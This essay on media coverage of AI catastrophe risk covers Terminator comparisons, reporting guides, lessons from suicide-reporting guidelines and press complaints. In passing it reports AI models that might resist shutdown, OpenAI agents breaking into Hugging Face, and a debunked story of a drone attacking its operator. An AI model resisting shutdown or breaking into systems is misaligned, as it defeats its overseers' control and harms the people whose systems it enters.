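Most researchers who discuss extinction on the record will eventually be asked whether it would look like *The Terminator*, and many have learned to say no. *Meet Earth's Guardians, the real-world X-men and women saving us* (Benson, 2017) quotes Shahar Avin, a researcher at a dinner in Cambridge: "It won't be about The Terminator!" Avin said the threat was more likely to be an algorithm selling online advertisements, which might realise that it could sell more if its readers were robots. Researchers had good reason to be tired of the comparison after years of articles illustrated with pictures of killer robots.

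skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who claims no relevant expertise, argues that the denial misleads people too. Researchers fear that AI may become more powerful than humans and may not share their goals, and that is also the premise of the films. Many researchers say the films are wrong because real AI wouldn't spontaneously hate humanity. But the films' Skynet doesn't hate humanity either. It decides that people are a threat, and in the second film it fights back when they try to switch it off. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and remove obstacles.

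skluug accepts that the time travel is absurd and that the films leave out much of what researchers worry about. A superintelligence wouldn't give people a fair fight, for instance, so an honest answer might be that the real danger is worse than the films. Some researchers also expect a slower disaster, in which people come to depend on systems that then fail. But people who ask about *The Terminator* want to know whether machines could really wipe out humanity. If a researcher says no and then describes machines wiping out humanity, they may suspect that he is hiding something.

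This is a good argument against a flat denial, which would be especially awkward for an AI company now that Anthropic has told its investors that models might resist shutdown. But a plain yes would also cause trouble. A headline writer would probably turn it into "AI will be like *The Terminator*, says scientist", next to a picture of a robot with a gun. A researcher who followed the rule that sources should say only what they want to see in print would avoid mentioning the film, but that looks evasive when the reporter has just asked about it. A better answer would separate what the film gets right from what it invents: "A future AI might resist being switched off without hating anyone, but the robots and the time travel are fiction."

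## Do model articles and reporting guides improve later coverage?

A well-prepared source can improve one interview, but most reporters who write about AI catastrophe will never speak to that source. Reaching them requires changing what newsrooms consider a good story on the subject, either by publishing a model article or by writing a reporting guide.

### How one good article might improve the next

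An exemplar story is a well-reported article that later reporters and editors use as a model. Editors who see a careful story attract readers have less reason to believe that only a frightening one will. A reporter covering an unfamiliar subject on a same-day deadline can find sources and checked wording in the exemplar. Careless coverage also looks worse to readers who have seen the exemplar.

It is plausible that model articles and reporting guides improve later coverage, since reporters already copy one another, but this has not been established. In 2023 several outlets repeated a blog post's mistaken account of an AI drone killing its operator, and good reporting could in principle spread the same way. It probably spreads more slowly, because repeating an anecdote takes a minute, while checking a new claim takes hours even with a good article to follow. Outlets also rarely publish their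 traffic figures, so an editor may never learn that a rival's careful article did well. Reporters who borrow an article's sources also repeat its omissions.

The closest thing to a test comes from coverage of two suicides in June 2018. *Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines* compared how ten American newspapers covered the deaths of the designer Kate Spade and, three days later, the chef Anthony Bourdain. After critics attacked the coverage of Spade's death, the coverage of Bourdain's followed expert guidelines more closely. The criticism may have caused the improvement, which would mean that publicly criticizing poor coverage can improve later coverage. But two deaths are very little evidence, and none of the ten newspapers followed the guidelines closely.

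### Vox, Euractiv and the Financial Times

A strong candidate for a model article is Piper (2018), *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which the American news site Vox published in December 2018. Piper went through nine questions and explained, among other things, why AI systems can find solutions that nobody expected and how they might come to improve themselves. She titled it as an argument rather than a forecast. She made the danger conditional on careless deployment, and near the top she described sceptics who think advanced AI is too distant to worry about and others who fear that hype will kill the field. She also warned readers that much of the confusion comes from "AI" referring to so many things. She was less precise about attribution, since "Many of the researchers working in AI today" could mean a tenth of them or most of them.

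The people who took up Piper's Vox article mostly agreed with it already. CHAI (2018), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced that it had influenced the article because Piper quoted Russell and his colleague Rosie Campbell. Two years later the EA Handbook (2020), a set of readings for effective altruists, included it. Neither is evidence that another newsroom copied it. NPR aired a similar basic conversation in September 2026 about why anyone feared for humanity, but an editor could have thought of that without reading Vox. The article would also be hard to imitate on deadline, since the Effective Altruism Forum gives its reading time as 43 minutes.

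Euractiv, a news site that covers European Union policy, offers another possible model in its detailed coverage of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. An employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, writing in a personal capacity, credited this coverage with helping policymakers see why the law should not exclude general-purpose AI models, and thought it might have shaped the final text. Tarbell runs fellowships that train reporters to cover AI, so its staff have an interest in believing that such reporting matters. Even if the claim is right, it is about influence on lawmakers, not on other journalists. Negotiations also produce drafts and amendments that reporters can quote, so they are easier to cover accurately than a forecast of extinction.

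The same employee cited two other successes. After Vox revealed that OpenAI had departing staff sign confidentiality agreements, the company promptly changed them. And an essay in the Financial Times by the investor Ian Hogarth, on the race to "god-like AI", reportedly helped persuade the British government to set up a taskforce on frontier AI, which Hogarth went on to chair. The essay was also one of the newspaper's most-read articles of the year. That may show that serious writing about AI risk can find an audience, but the phrase "god-like" may have attracted the readers.

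### Eighteen pitfalls

Written rules are easier to copy than a model article. The best-known set for AI is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. The blog post that introduced it, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, describes their analysis of more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They grouped the faults under four headings: misleading comparisons between AI and humans, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of sources with something to sell, and failure to discuss limitations.

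Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a December 2019 New York Times article about Bakpax, a program for marking homework that shut down in May 2022. The article said the program's auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", but it actually compared students' answers with correct answers already in the system. They counted 19 problems in the article, which relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and hardly mentioned the work teachers did to keep the program running.

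In another example, an accurate fact appeared too late in an article to help readers. In 2019 CNN reported that AI might be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. The review it covered had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted by CNN said the poor standard of evaluation was the real story. CNN put that quotation near the end, under a headline that gave the opposite impression. The article's picture showed a robot shaking hands with a human, although the software analysed medical scans.

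Kapoor and Narayanan did not report how often each pitfall occurred, so the checklist can help an editor spot pitfalls but can't show which ones are common. Only two researchers judged what counted as a pitfall.

The *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit*, from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, recommends the checklist and four other guides to ethical reporting. One, from the Columbia Journalism Review, suggests questions to ask about training data and how companies test their models. Another, by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, lists problematic headlines and stresses human control over machines. The third gives five recommendations from a London School of Economics blog, and the fourth covers choosing better pictures. Most of the guides take less than half an hour to read. News agencies have written rules too. In 2023 the Associated Press added a chapter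 on AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, and advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems.

None of this shows that the guides changed coverage. To find out, researchers would have to compare a newsroom's coverage before and after it adopted a guide, as others have done with guides to reporting on suicide.

### The checklist meets an extinction warning

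The 2023 statement on extinction is a good test of whether the checklist suits catastrophe stories.

Pitfall 11 is treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties. It applies well to the statement, because Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it while running companies that build frontier AI. A reporter who used the checklist would mention that interest and also quote signatories who didn't run such companies. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn that an article based on company sources will probably be too optimistic about the product's benefits. When executives describe a risk instead, the reporter has to work out whether their interest leads them to overstate or understate it, and the critics disagree about that.

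Pitfall 6 is repeating comparisons between AI and major historical transformations, such as the invention of electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan had marketing in mind, but the statement made a similar comparison by putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear weapons destroyed two cities, but AI has no such record. A reporter who repeated the comparison should have explained that the signatories were ranking a danger they expected beside two that had already killed people. Applying the checklist here improves the story without making it less serious.

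Pitfall 1 is harder to use. It covers describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, "or implying that they may soon be able to do so". Avoiding this is sensible in an article about homework software, but many signatories feared that AI could act beyond human control, and nobody can report their warning without mentioning that possibility. By 2026 the rule could also have led a careful editor to delete accurate sentences. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and readers would have learned less about what happened from "OpenAI's software malfunctioned".

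The checklist dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and was written to counter exaggerated claims about products. Its writers end their blog post by complaining that talk of AI wiping out humanity overshadows current problems such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi later looked for this effect among readers and did not find it. A guide to catastrophe claims would keep the advice about sources, pictures and unexplained numbers. It would replace the general suspicion of talk about autonomous AI with advice to check whether a system has already done what is claimed, has done it in a test, or is expected to do it.

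### Vienna, 1987

The best evidence that guidelines can change reporting comes from coverage of suicide. Prominent or detailed stories can lead to further suicides, which researchers call the Werther effect, while stories about people who came through a crisis seem to prevent some.

Suicides on Vienna's subway rose sharply between 1984 and mid-1987, and sensational reports were common. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then drew up guidelines and began discussions with the press. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, reported that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting. The Viennese Experience 1980-1996*, counted attempts as well as deaths and put the fall at more than 80%. *Strategies for Reducing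 Suicide at Railroads* gives the underlying numbers as 19 people in the first half of 1987 and three in the second.

The drop was sudden and lasting, but data from one city with no comparison group can't rule out other causes. Numbers often fall on their own after an unusual rise, although they don't usually stay down for years. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr also note in *News for life* that the Viennese researchers relied on unsystematic observations of how the news had changed.

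Researchers who later examined the whole country found somewhat stronger evidence. They estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 149. The fall was concentrated where the cooperating newspapers had the widest reach, as one would expect if the newspapers had caused it.

The Vienna experiment is a poor model for AI coverage in one respect. According to Sonneck and colleagues, the discussions ended in an agreement to abstain from reporting on suicides, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of not reporting, rather than of reporting better. Newspapers can't omit a warning that AI may escape human control, or an attack by a company's AI agents, the way they can omit a private death, because readers need to know about them.

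### What guidelines changed elsewhere

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen of the studies measured reporting quality before and after guidelines appeared. The table gives the relative change in the share of news items that followed a recommendation. For example, a 33% increase would take the share from 30% to about 40%.

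| Recommendation | Studies | Change after guidelines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | +56% | +30% to +88% |
| Don't describe the method | 12 | +33% | +15% to +53% |
| Don't reduce the cause to a single factor | 10 | +16% | +2% to +33% |
| Don't use sensational language in headlines | 12 | +6% | −1% to +13% |
| Don't use photographs, video, recordings or social media links | 11 | −1% | −6% to +4% |

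Journalists added facts and left out dangerous details, but headlines and pictures barely changed. That is discouraging for AI coverage, since these cause many of the complaints about catastrophe stories. The estimated improvement in headlines may even be too high, because a statistical check suggested that small studies had inflated it. But if most headlines were already acceptable, there was little room for improvement. If 90% were acceptable, for example, that share could rise by at most a ninth.

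Only three of the studies measured suicides. Their combined estimate was 3% fewer suicides after the guidelines, but the true effect could have been anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from these studies.

Guidelines can also exist for years without most journalists following them. *Online media reporting of suicides* (Utterson, Daoud and Dutta, 2017) checked 229 British articles from one month against the advice of the Samaritans, a mental health charity, and found that 199 broke at least one rule. The test was strict, since an otherwise responsible article failed if it didn't tell readers where to find help. *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers* (Chun, Kim and Lee, 2018) also reports poor compliance in South Korea. Improvements don't always last. Arendt and colleagues cite an American study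 in which sensational headlines became less common after guidelines appeared, then returned to their original level.

The death of the actor Robin Williams in August 2014 allowed a rough comparison of Canadian and American coverage. That April, Canadian journalists, broadcasters and the country's Mental Health Commission had worked together on guidelines and checklists for reporting on suicide. Of the Canadian articles about Williams, 85% followed at least 70% of the advice. *Media coverage of Robin Williams’ suicide in the United States* reports that American coverage was worse on several important points. Of 63 American articles, 46% described how he died, and only 11% told readers where to seek help. The two countries' newspapers may have differed before 2014, so the comparison can't show how much the joint work contributed.

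### Talking to editors

Researchers who study guidelines for reporting on suicide tend to believe that sending them out is not enough. In *Media guidelines for the responsible reporting of suicide*, Bohanna and Wang (2012) found that journalists generally knew little about the guidelines, seldom used them and had a low opinion of them. They concluded that consulting journalists, training them and giving them a sense of ownership of the guidelines would probably work best.

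In Switzerland, researchers surveyed newspaper coverage of suicide for eight months, announced the results at a press conference and sent guidelines to every newspaper editor. They also met the editor-in-chief of the main tabloid to discuss the findings. A second survey about three years later found that there were more articles about suicide, but that they were better. *An exercise in improving suicide reporting in print media* (2000) calls the meeting "probably the most effective means of intervention", but nobody tested its effect separately from that of the publicity and the guidelines.

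Scotti Requena and colleagues had planned to compare guidelines accompanied by workshops or briefings against those without them, but many of the studies had recorded too little about this. They relied instead on their own experience of carrying out several of the studies. Australia's guidelines improved some aspects of reporting that other guidelines didn't, such as caution in covering celebrity deaths. Journalists there had helped write the guidelines and received briefings and visits afterwards. In Canada, some journalists opposed the 2009 guidelines, and the results were weaker, though *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* still found improvements in a sample of 988 articles.

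Arendt and colleagues tested training more directly in 2019. They invited 63 German newsrooms to take online training built around a short video of an expert explaining how to report suicide responsibly, but only 22 took part. Three coders then read 4,015 articles from before, during and after the campaign, and counted those that named the method or place of a suicide. After each of two rounds of training, the daily number of such articles across the German press fell by about half.

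The trained newsrooms improved no more than the 41 that had declined the training, so something else may have caused the fall. Trained newsrooms did account for a smaller share of the days on which many harmful stories appeared at once, with four of 13 such days before the training and four of 19 afterwards. But those numbers are small, and Arendt and colleagues looked for the pattern only after noticing it in a graph. The training also did not lead to more stories about recovery, which made up just 3.4% of the total. In an earlier experiment, journalism students who saw similar material wrote better articles, but they had no editor or rival to worry about.

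It would also be harder to persuade editors to follow guidelines on AI catastrophe stories than guidelines on suicide coverage. Suicide researchers can tell an editor that a particular detail may lead to a death, and the World Health Organization supports their advice. Nobody has shown that a misleading headline about extinction does comparable harm. Editors would have good reason to reject guidelines that came from Anthropic or from a campaign to stop the company.

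The Swiss approach would suit AI better than the Viennese one, because it asked newspapers to change how they reported rather than to stop reporting. Researchers without ties to the AI companies could compare several months of headlines with what the sources had actually said, then visit each newsroom to show it its own results. They would need to include the editors who write headlines and choose pictures, because headlines and pictures are among the faults that suicide guidelines have done least to correct, and training reporters alone would miss them. They should also repeat the comparison a year or two later to see whether any improvement lasted, and include newsrooms they had not visited to see whether the visits made a difference.

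## Can complaints and corrections make exaggeration costly?

Guidelines work only if editors choose to follow them. Complaints might give editors a stronger reason to be careful, because an exaggerated story that draws complaints can take up staff time, require corrections, damage the outlet's reputation or lose it sources.

Suppose an editor can run either a careful version of a story about AI catastrophe or one that is stronger than the evidence supports. The outlet gains from the stronger version if:

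G > (p × C) + L

An outlet gains from publishing the stronger version of a story when G > pC + L. G is the value of the extra audience that version attracts, p is the chance that somebody complains successfully, and C is what the outlet loses if they do. L is the trust and access to sources that the outlet can expect to lose even if nobody complains. Editors don't calculate this explicitly, but they learn from experience which stories attract readers and which cause trouble.

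Here is an example with invented numbers. The stronger version attracts 50,000 extra readers worth a penny each, so G is £500. A successful complaint would cost £4,000 in editors' and lawyers' time, and with a 5% chance of one, the expected cost is £200. Lost trust and access cost another £100. The outlet therefore gains £200 on average by exaggerating. If the chance of a successful complaint were 10%, it would break even, and at 20% it would lose £400.

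Now suppose nobody has a reason to complain, as with most exaggerated forecasts of extinction. The chance of a penalty falls to zero, and the gain from exaggerating rises to £400. Even a £1 million fine wouldn't deter an outlet that is certain never to pay it. Only L remains, and it will be small if readers can't spot the exaggeration and the source doesn't mind it. Anyone who wants to make exaggeration about AI costlier should therefore focus less on the size of the penalty than on who will complain.

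### Asking the outlet, or answering it in public

The easiest way to complain is to write to the reporter or ask the editor for a correction. Most corrections in British newspapers are made without a regulator's involvement. Dagoula, Katsirea and Harrison (2025), in *The Independent Press Standards Organisation and accuracy*, counted the corrections that four newspapers printed in 2016. The Times printed 294, the Daily Mail 78, the Daily Telegraph 36 and The Sun 33. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator that most British newspapers belong to and pay for, was involved in only 16 of these 441 corrections.

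The high figure for The Times is probably due more to a willingness to correct small errors than to carelessness. A senior editor handled complaints there, and 85% of the corrections appeared within a week. At The Sun, half took more than 28 days.

Those figures leave out the requests that editors refused or ignored. In an old American study described in Nieman Lab, journalism researcher Scott Maier found that 97% of factual errors reported to ten daily newspapers went uncorrected. Yet most American editors and reporters said in surveys that a correction "always" follows a detected error. The Washington Post's ombudsman once found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them years old.

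A public rebuttal doesn't need an editor's agreement. In April 2016 the Future of Life Institute published *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016), a reply to two articles in the online magazine Slate, neither of which was a catastrophe story. In one, Adam Elkus accused Stuart Russell of ignoring the question of which humans should decide a machine's values. Conn's reply, which any editor could have checked, was that Elkus had relied on snippets from a single interview and that Russell had discussed that question in a CERN talk three months earlier.

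The reply to the other article was mostly a counter-argument. Michael Chorost had written in Slate that an AI without feelings couldn't want anything, let alone want to resist humans. Conn answered that software can pursue a goal without feelings, as a word processor marks spelling mistakes without caring about them. This is a good answer, but Slate didn't have to publish a correction just because its contributor had the weaker argument.

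Conn mentions no correction from Slate. The magazine did publish an interview with Russell that Conn thought reasonable, two days after Elkus's article, but this was before the rebuttal. Conn also accepted that rebuttals come late, after an article has already raised public doubts. Few of Slate's readers were likely to look for a reply on the institute's website, so the rebuttal probably did Slate almost no harm.

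### What IPSO can order

IPSO's *Our complaints process* sets out a slower route. Anyone may complain about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact, normally within four months of publication. If IPSO thinks the newspaper may have broken the Editors' Code, it usually gives the two sides up to 28 days to settle the matter. If they don't, IPSO investigates and a committee decides. When the committee upholds a complaint, it can make the newspaper print a correction or an adjudication, which is a ruling against the newspaper. The committee chooses the wording, size and position, but it can't order an apology.

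The accuracy clause covers headlines that the text doesn't support, and it requires newspapers to distinguish comment, conjecture and fact. Newspapers have lost cases for leaving out a detail. IPSO's *A question of accuracy* describes an article whose subheading said "medics" had rejected a 9.3% pay offer, although no doctor or nurse would have received that much. Only staff in a pay band that includes healthcare and catering assistants were eligible. IPSO found the article misleading and required an adjudication.

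IPSO may reject a complaint about an AI catastrophe story if it only argues a point of opinion, such as that a 10% chance of extinction is absurdly high. A complaint about who said what has a better chance, but Johnson explains in *Understanding third-party complaints* that IPSO considers whether it can fairly investigate without the person whose views or words are in question. If a newspaper attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, any reader could point to the original posts, but IPSO might still want to hear from one of the two men.

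Many AI stories also fall outside IPSO's remit because they are about events in California. Three large publishers, Reach, News UK and Associated, have an exemption for online-only stories that don't concern events or people in the UK. If MailOnline, which belongs to Associated, misreported a safety test at Anthropic, IPSO probably couldn't consider a complaint unless the story was based on one in the group's British print titles. According to IPSO's *Complaints FAQs*, the Guardian, the Independent and the Financial Times don't belong to IPSO, so readers have to complain to them directly.

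Few complaints to IPSO are upheld or settled. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) reports that IPSO recorded 6,284 complaints in 2025 and upheld 53, or 0.8%. The total is less than 4% even when every settlement with a publisher is included. IPSO has never fined a newspaper or opened a standards investigation, the procedure meant for serious or repeated failings. The panel criticises IPSO and wants publishers to join a rival system, and its percentages include complaints without merit. IPSO upheld 14% of the complaints it investigated in 2024 (43 of 307).

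None of these figures can be used as p in the inequality, because they are shares of complaints and p depends on how many exaggerated stories draw a complaint.

### "Irrefutable evidence" in The Mail on Sunday

IPSO can act against exaggeration without settling a scientific dispute, as a climate case shows. On February 5, 2017, The Mail on Sunday ran a three-page story under a headline that began "EXPOSED", according to Press Gazette. The story was about John Bates, a former scientist at America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who objected to how colleagues had archived the data behind a 2015 paper that found no pause in global warming. The newspaper said that Bates had "irrefutable evidence" that the paper rested on misleading data, and that world leaders had been "duped".

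The complaint came from Bob Ward, who runs communications for the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics. A later IPSO ruling, *18693-17 Ward v The Mail on Sunday* (2018), summarises the result. The newspaper was entitled to report Bates's views, but it had gone "much further" than his concerns and implied dishonesty that he hadn't alleged. IPSO did not fault the newspaper for reporting the claim that scientists had timed the paper to influence the Paris climate conference, because it had attributed that claim to Bates.

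The committee mostly compared the article with its source, and it could do the same with a claim about catastrophe. A member newspaper would be open to a complaint if it printed "AI has a 10% chance of killing us by 2030" as a fact, but fairly safe if it printed "Anthropic researcher fears AI could kill us," even if the fear was groundless.

The Mail on Sunday printed the adjudication on September 17, more than seven months after the story. iMediaEthics' *'World leaders were duped over global warming?'* reported that the newspaper also had to place the ruling at the top of the original article online. The newspaper had already repeated the disputed claims in two further articles, on February 12 and 19. Ward complained about those too, but IPSO declined to find a second breach. The articles had appeared before its investigation began, and it held that the newspaper could stand by its coverage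 until IPSO ruled against it. The newspaper only had to print a clarification. An outlet can therefore repeat an exaggeration while the story is fresh with little additional penalty.

Opinion pieces get even more latitude. In April 2019 David Rose, who had written the Bates story, attacked a BBC climate programme narrated by David Attenborough. Grantham Research Institute's *IPSO fails again to rule against lukewarmer propaganda* (2020) is Ward's own account of the complaint that followed. The newspaper admitted that Rose's figure for low-carbon electricity (56%) was wrong, then replaced it with 53%, when the correct figure was 49%. Eighteen months after the complaint, IPSO found no breach and emphasised that this was an opinion piece on a contentious issue. Much of the argument about AI extinction in September 2026 also took place in columns and editorials, where newspapers could use a similar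 defence.

IPSO doesn't appear to have ruled on a story about AI risk. The nearest case concerns a Telegraph article about a family whose existence nobody could confirm. Readers speculated that AI had invented the story. The newspaper denied this, but admitted that the pictures were stock photographs and that it couldn't verify the details. IPSO upheld a complaint from somebody with no connection to the article. The consequences for the Telegraph were fairly serious. According to Press Gazette, it investigated internally, lost confidence in the article and removed it. It also apologised publicly. So an outsider's complaint can succeed even when the supposed subjects of a story may not exist, provided the outlet can't support its facts.

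### Lord Lawson on the *Today* programme

Broadcasters in Britain can break the rules by failing to challenge a guest. On August 10, 2017, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic. He claimed that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over ten years and that all the experts denied any increase in extreme weather. Nobody on air corrected him. BBC News' *BBC wrong to not challenge climate sceptic Lord Lawson* reported that the BBC's own complaints unit ruled against the programme. Leading scientists then made two complaints to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

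According to Prosser (2018), in *Regulator finds BBC in breach of due impartiality rule*, Ofcom accepted Lawson's statement that Britain taxed fossil fuels and subsidised renewable energy, which was true of the UK though not of the whole world. But it found his claims about temperature and extreme weather false and insufficiently challenged. BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards* reports that this was Ofcom's first finding against the BBC since it began regulating the corporation that year. Prosser mentions no fine. The BBC had already published a report on the interview's inaccuracies and examined some of the claims on the next day's programme.

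A similar complaint about AI would be harder to win. The *Newsnight* presenter barely challenged Hinton in September 2026, but Ofcom couldn't check an estimate of extinction risk the way it could check Lawson's figures against temperature records. A complainant could object only that the programme had treated a disputed opinion as established, which is a matter of judgment. The complaint would be much stronger if a guest had said that OpenAI's agents never broke into Hugging Face.

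### The drone that killed nobody

Within about a day, outlets corrected the false story of an AI drone killing its operator, without a ruling. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone, trained to prioritize destroying missile sites, attacked the human operator who kept telling it not to destroy them. The society published his account in an online summary of the conference, and news outlets reported it on June 1.

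That evening the Air Force denied that any such test had taken place, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The next day the society added a notice to its summary. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke".

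The correction came quickly because the claim was about a past event, and the Air Force knew whether it had run the test. The Air Force also had staff to answer reporters and didn't want the public to think its drones attacked their operators.

But the correction seems to have done the outlets little harm. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* is the original article with a new headline and an update at the top, and its URL still contains the false claim. Vice rewrote its story around the denial, while The War Zone inserted an update into the original text. The retraction also became a story, as in South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. An outlet could therefore keep the readers it had gained from the false version and attract more with the correction. In the inequality, p was close to 1, but C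 was so small that the mistake may still have been a net gain. The claim also kept circulating, and PolitiFact was still debunking an Instagram video about it on June 5.

The outlets may not have exaggerated on purpose. If Hamilton misspoke, they repeated a mistake that was already in the society's summary. An Air Force spokeswoman said instead that people had taken his comments out of context. The columnist in Fast Company Middle East, who also covers technology, blamed exhaustion and wrote that many of the reporters involved were excellent but had to work too fast. The threat of a complaint deters an editor who knows a story is overstated much more than a tired reporter who believes it, although it may persuade the newsroom to make one more phone call.

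### OpenAI complains to NBC

People inside a company may know of errors that outsiders can't see, but companies also complain about accurate stories. In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofit groups that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the reporter's funding, not the facts. It objected that the reporter's pay came from a fellowship run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

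OpenAI had a fair point, because readers should know when a reporter's income comes partly from an organisation in the story. They learned this only because the company complained. NBC would have done better to announce the change, since people who had already read the story had no reason to look again.

The complaint did not dispute the reporting. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the journalism instead of addressing its findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, so the complaint is the only source for its side. NBC kept the story, and Tani doesn't report that it dropped any others. But an editor who has dealt with one such complaint may hesitate to assign another critical story to a reporter on a fellowship, even if the facts are solid.

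### Who can afford to complain?

Most successful complainants had time, expertise or an institution behind them. Ward pursued The Mail on Sunday for years as part of his job, leading scientists complained to Ofcom about the BBC, and the Air Force and OpenAI both employ press officers. A researcher like Hubinger would have to find the time himself. Complaining can also take persistence. The BBC at first rejected a complaint by Ward and others about an earlier Lawson interview, in February 2014, as Ward recalled in an LSE blog post.

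Software that makes complaining almost effortless can create a lot of work for the regulator and newspapers without making any one complaint more likely to be right. In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints about newspaper coverage of Misan Harriman, the chairman of London's Southbank Centre, about four times as many as it recorded in all of 2025. They came through a platform that writes complaint letters at the click of a button. Ponsford (2026), in *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*, reports that IPSO suspected AI had written many of them. Some people told IPSO they hadn't understood that the platform would share their data. Harriman had also complained himself, and IPSO was handling his complaints in the normal way.

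Outlets that have done nothing wrong also have to answer complaints. After IPSO cleared his 2019 article, Rose protested on Twitter that he had spent many unpaid hours defending himself. The inequality leaves this cost out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company complains about every critical story, and each complaint takes £600 of staff time to answer. The outlet pays this whichever version it runs, careful or stronger, so the complaints give it no reason to prefer the careful one. And if the careful version would earn only £400, the outlet would lose money by running it instead of dropping the story.

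Lost access can work the same way, because a company may stop talking to a reporter over an exaggeration or over an accurate story that embarrassed it. Complaints improve reporting only when an exaggerated story causes the reporter more trouble than an accurate one. A campaign against AI sensationalism that encouraged everyone to complain about alarming stories without checking them first could easily reduce coverage rather than improve it. A useful complaint would quote the original statement beside the published one and ask for a specific change, such as restoring "more than" and "within the next decade" to Hubinger's estimate.

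### What happens after a correction

Fewer people usually see a correction than saw the mistake. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) states that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals. Poynter (2012) describes an NBC New York tweet that wrongly claimed New York police had ordered the station's helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests. NBC's accounts tweeted corrections, but these spread less widely than the error. One tweet doesn't establish a rule, but a report that a drone killed its operator would probably spread further than a correction saying the test never happened.

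Readers who do see a correction generally learn from it. MediaPost's *When The Press Slips Up* describes an experiment in which 2,862 people saw mock tweets about a story the New York Times had to retract, in which a man left Canada to become an executioner for Islamic State. The retraction made their beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. The loss of trust was small compared with the gain in accuracy, and it occurred even when the outlet retracted the story before anybody had questioned it.

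Editors therefore have an incentive to stay silent about a mistake, because admitting it loses some trust that the outlet might have kept. Heavier penalties could make this worse. The American Press Institute warns that journalists who fear discipline may hide their errors, which leads to more errors because nobody learns from them. The New York Times tries to avoid this by praising writers who volunteer corrections of their own work.

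There isn't much evidence that corrections change an outlet's later conduct. News Co/Lab found little research on journalistic corrections in the digital age, and the climate cases are discouraging. In 2014 the BBC accepted that it should have told listeners that Lawson held a minority view on climate science. Three years later it made a similar mistake with the same guest on the same programme, which particularly concerned Ofcom. The Mail on Sunday printed a long adjudication against Rose's work in 2017, then published an article by him with admitted errors in 2019. These cases may make corrections look less effective than they are, though, because an outlet that learned from its first mistake wouldn't have attracted a second complaint.

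Regulation has changed how newspapers handle complaints. Dagoula and colleagues found that the Daily Telegraph had no regular place for corrections until IPSO existed, and concluded that IPSO had made the process more systematic at all four newspapers. They didn't measure whether the newspapers then made fewer mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to check samples of an outlet's articles from before and after an upheld complaint, and compare them with articles from similar outlets that had no complaint.

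## Does outside funding of AI journalism improve it or bias it?

Reporters who understand AI make fewer mistakes, but they are expensive, and most outlets are short of money. Some newsrooms therefore use outside funding to pay for them. The money comes from donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe and from companies that build it.

### What the Tarbell Center pays for

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022. In its main programme, described in Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows train in AI and journalism for three months, including a week together in person, and then work as newsroom reporters for nine months. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME, MIT Technology Review and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on their experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, earn $115,000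 to $135,000.

Those salaries have risen quickly. In January 2026 the ranges were $60,000 to $80,000 and $90,000 to $110,000 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*). Higher pay should help newsrooms compete with the software salaries that Timothy B. Lee mentioned.

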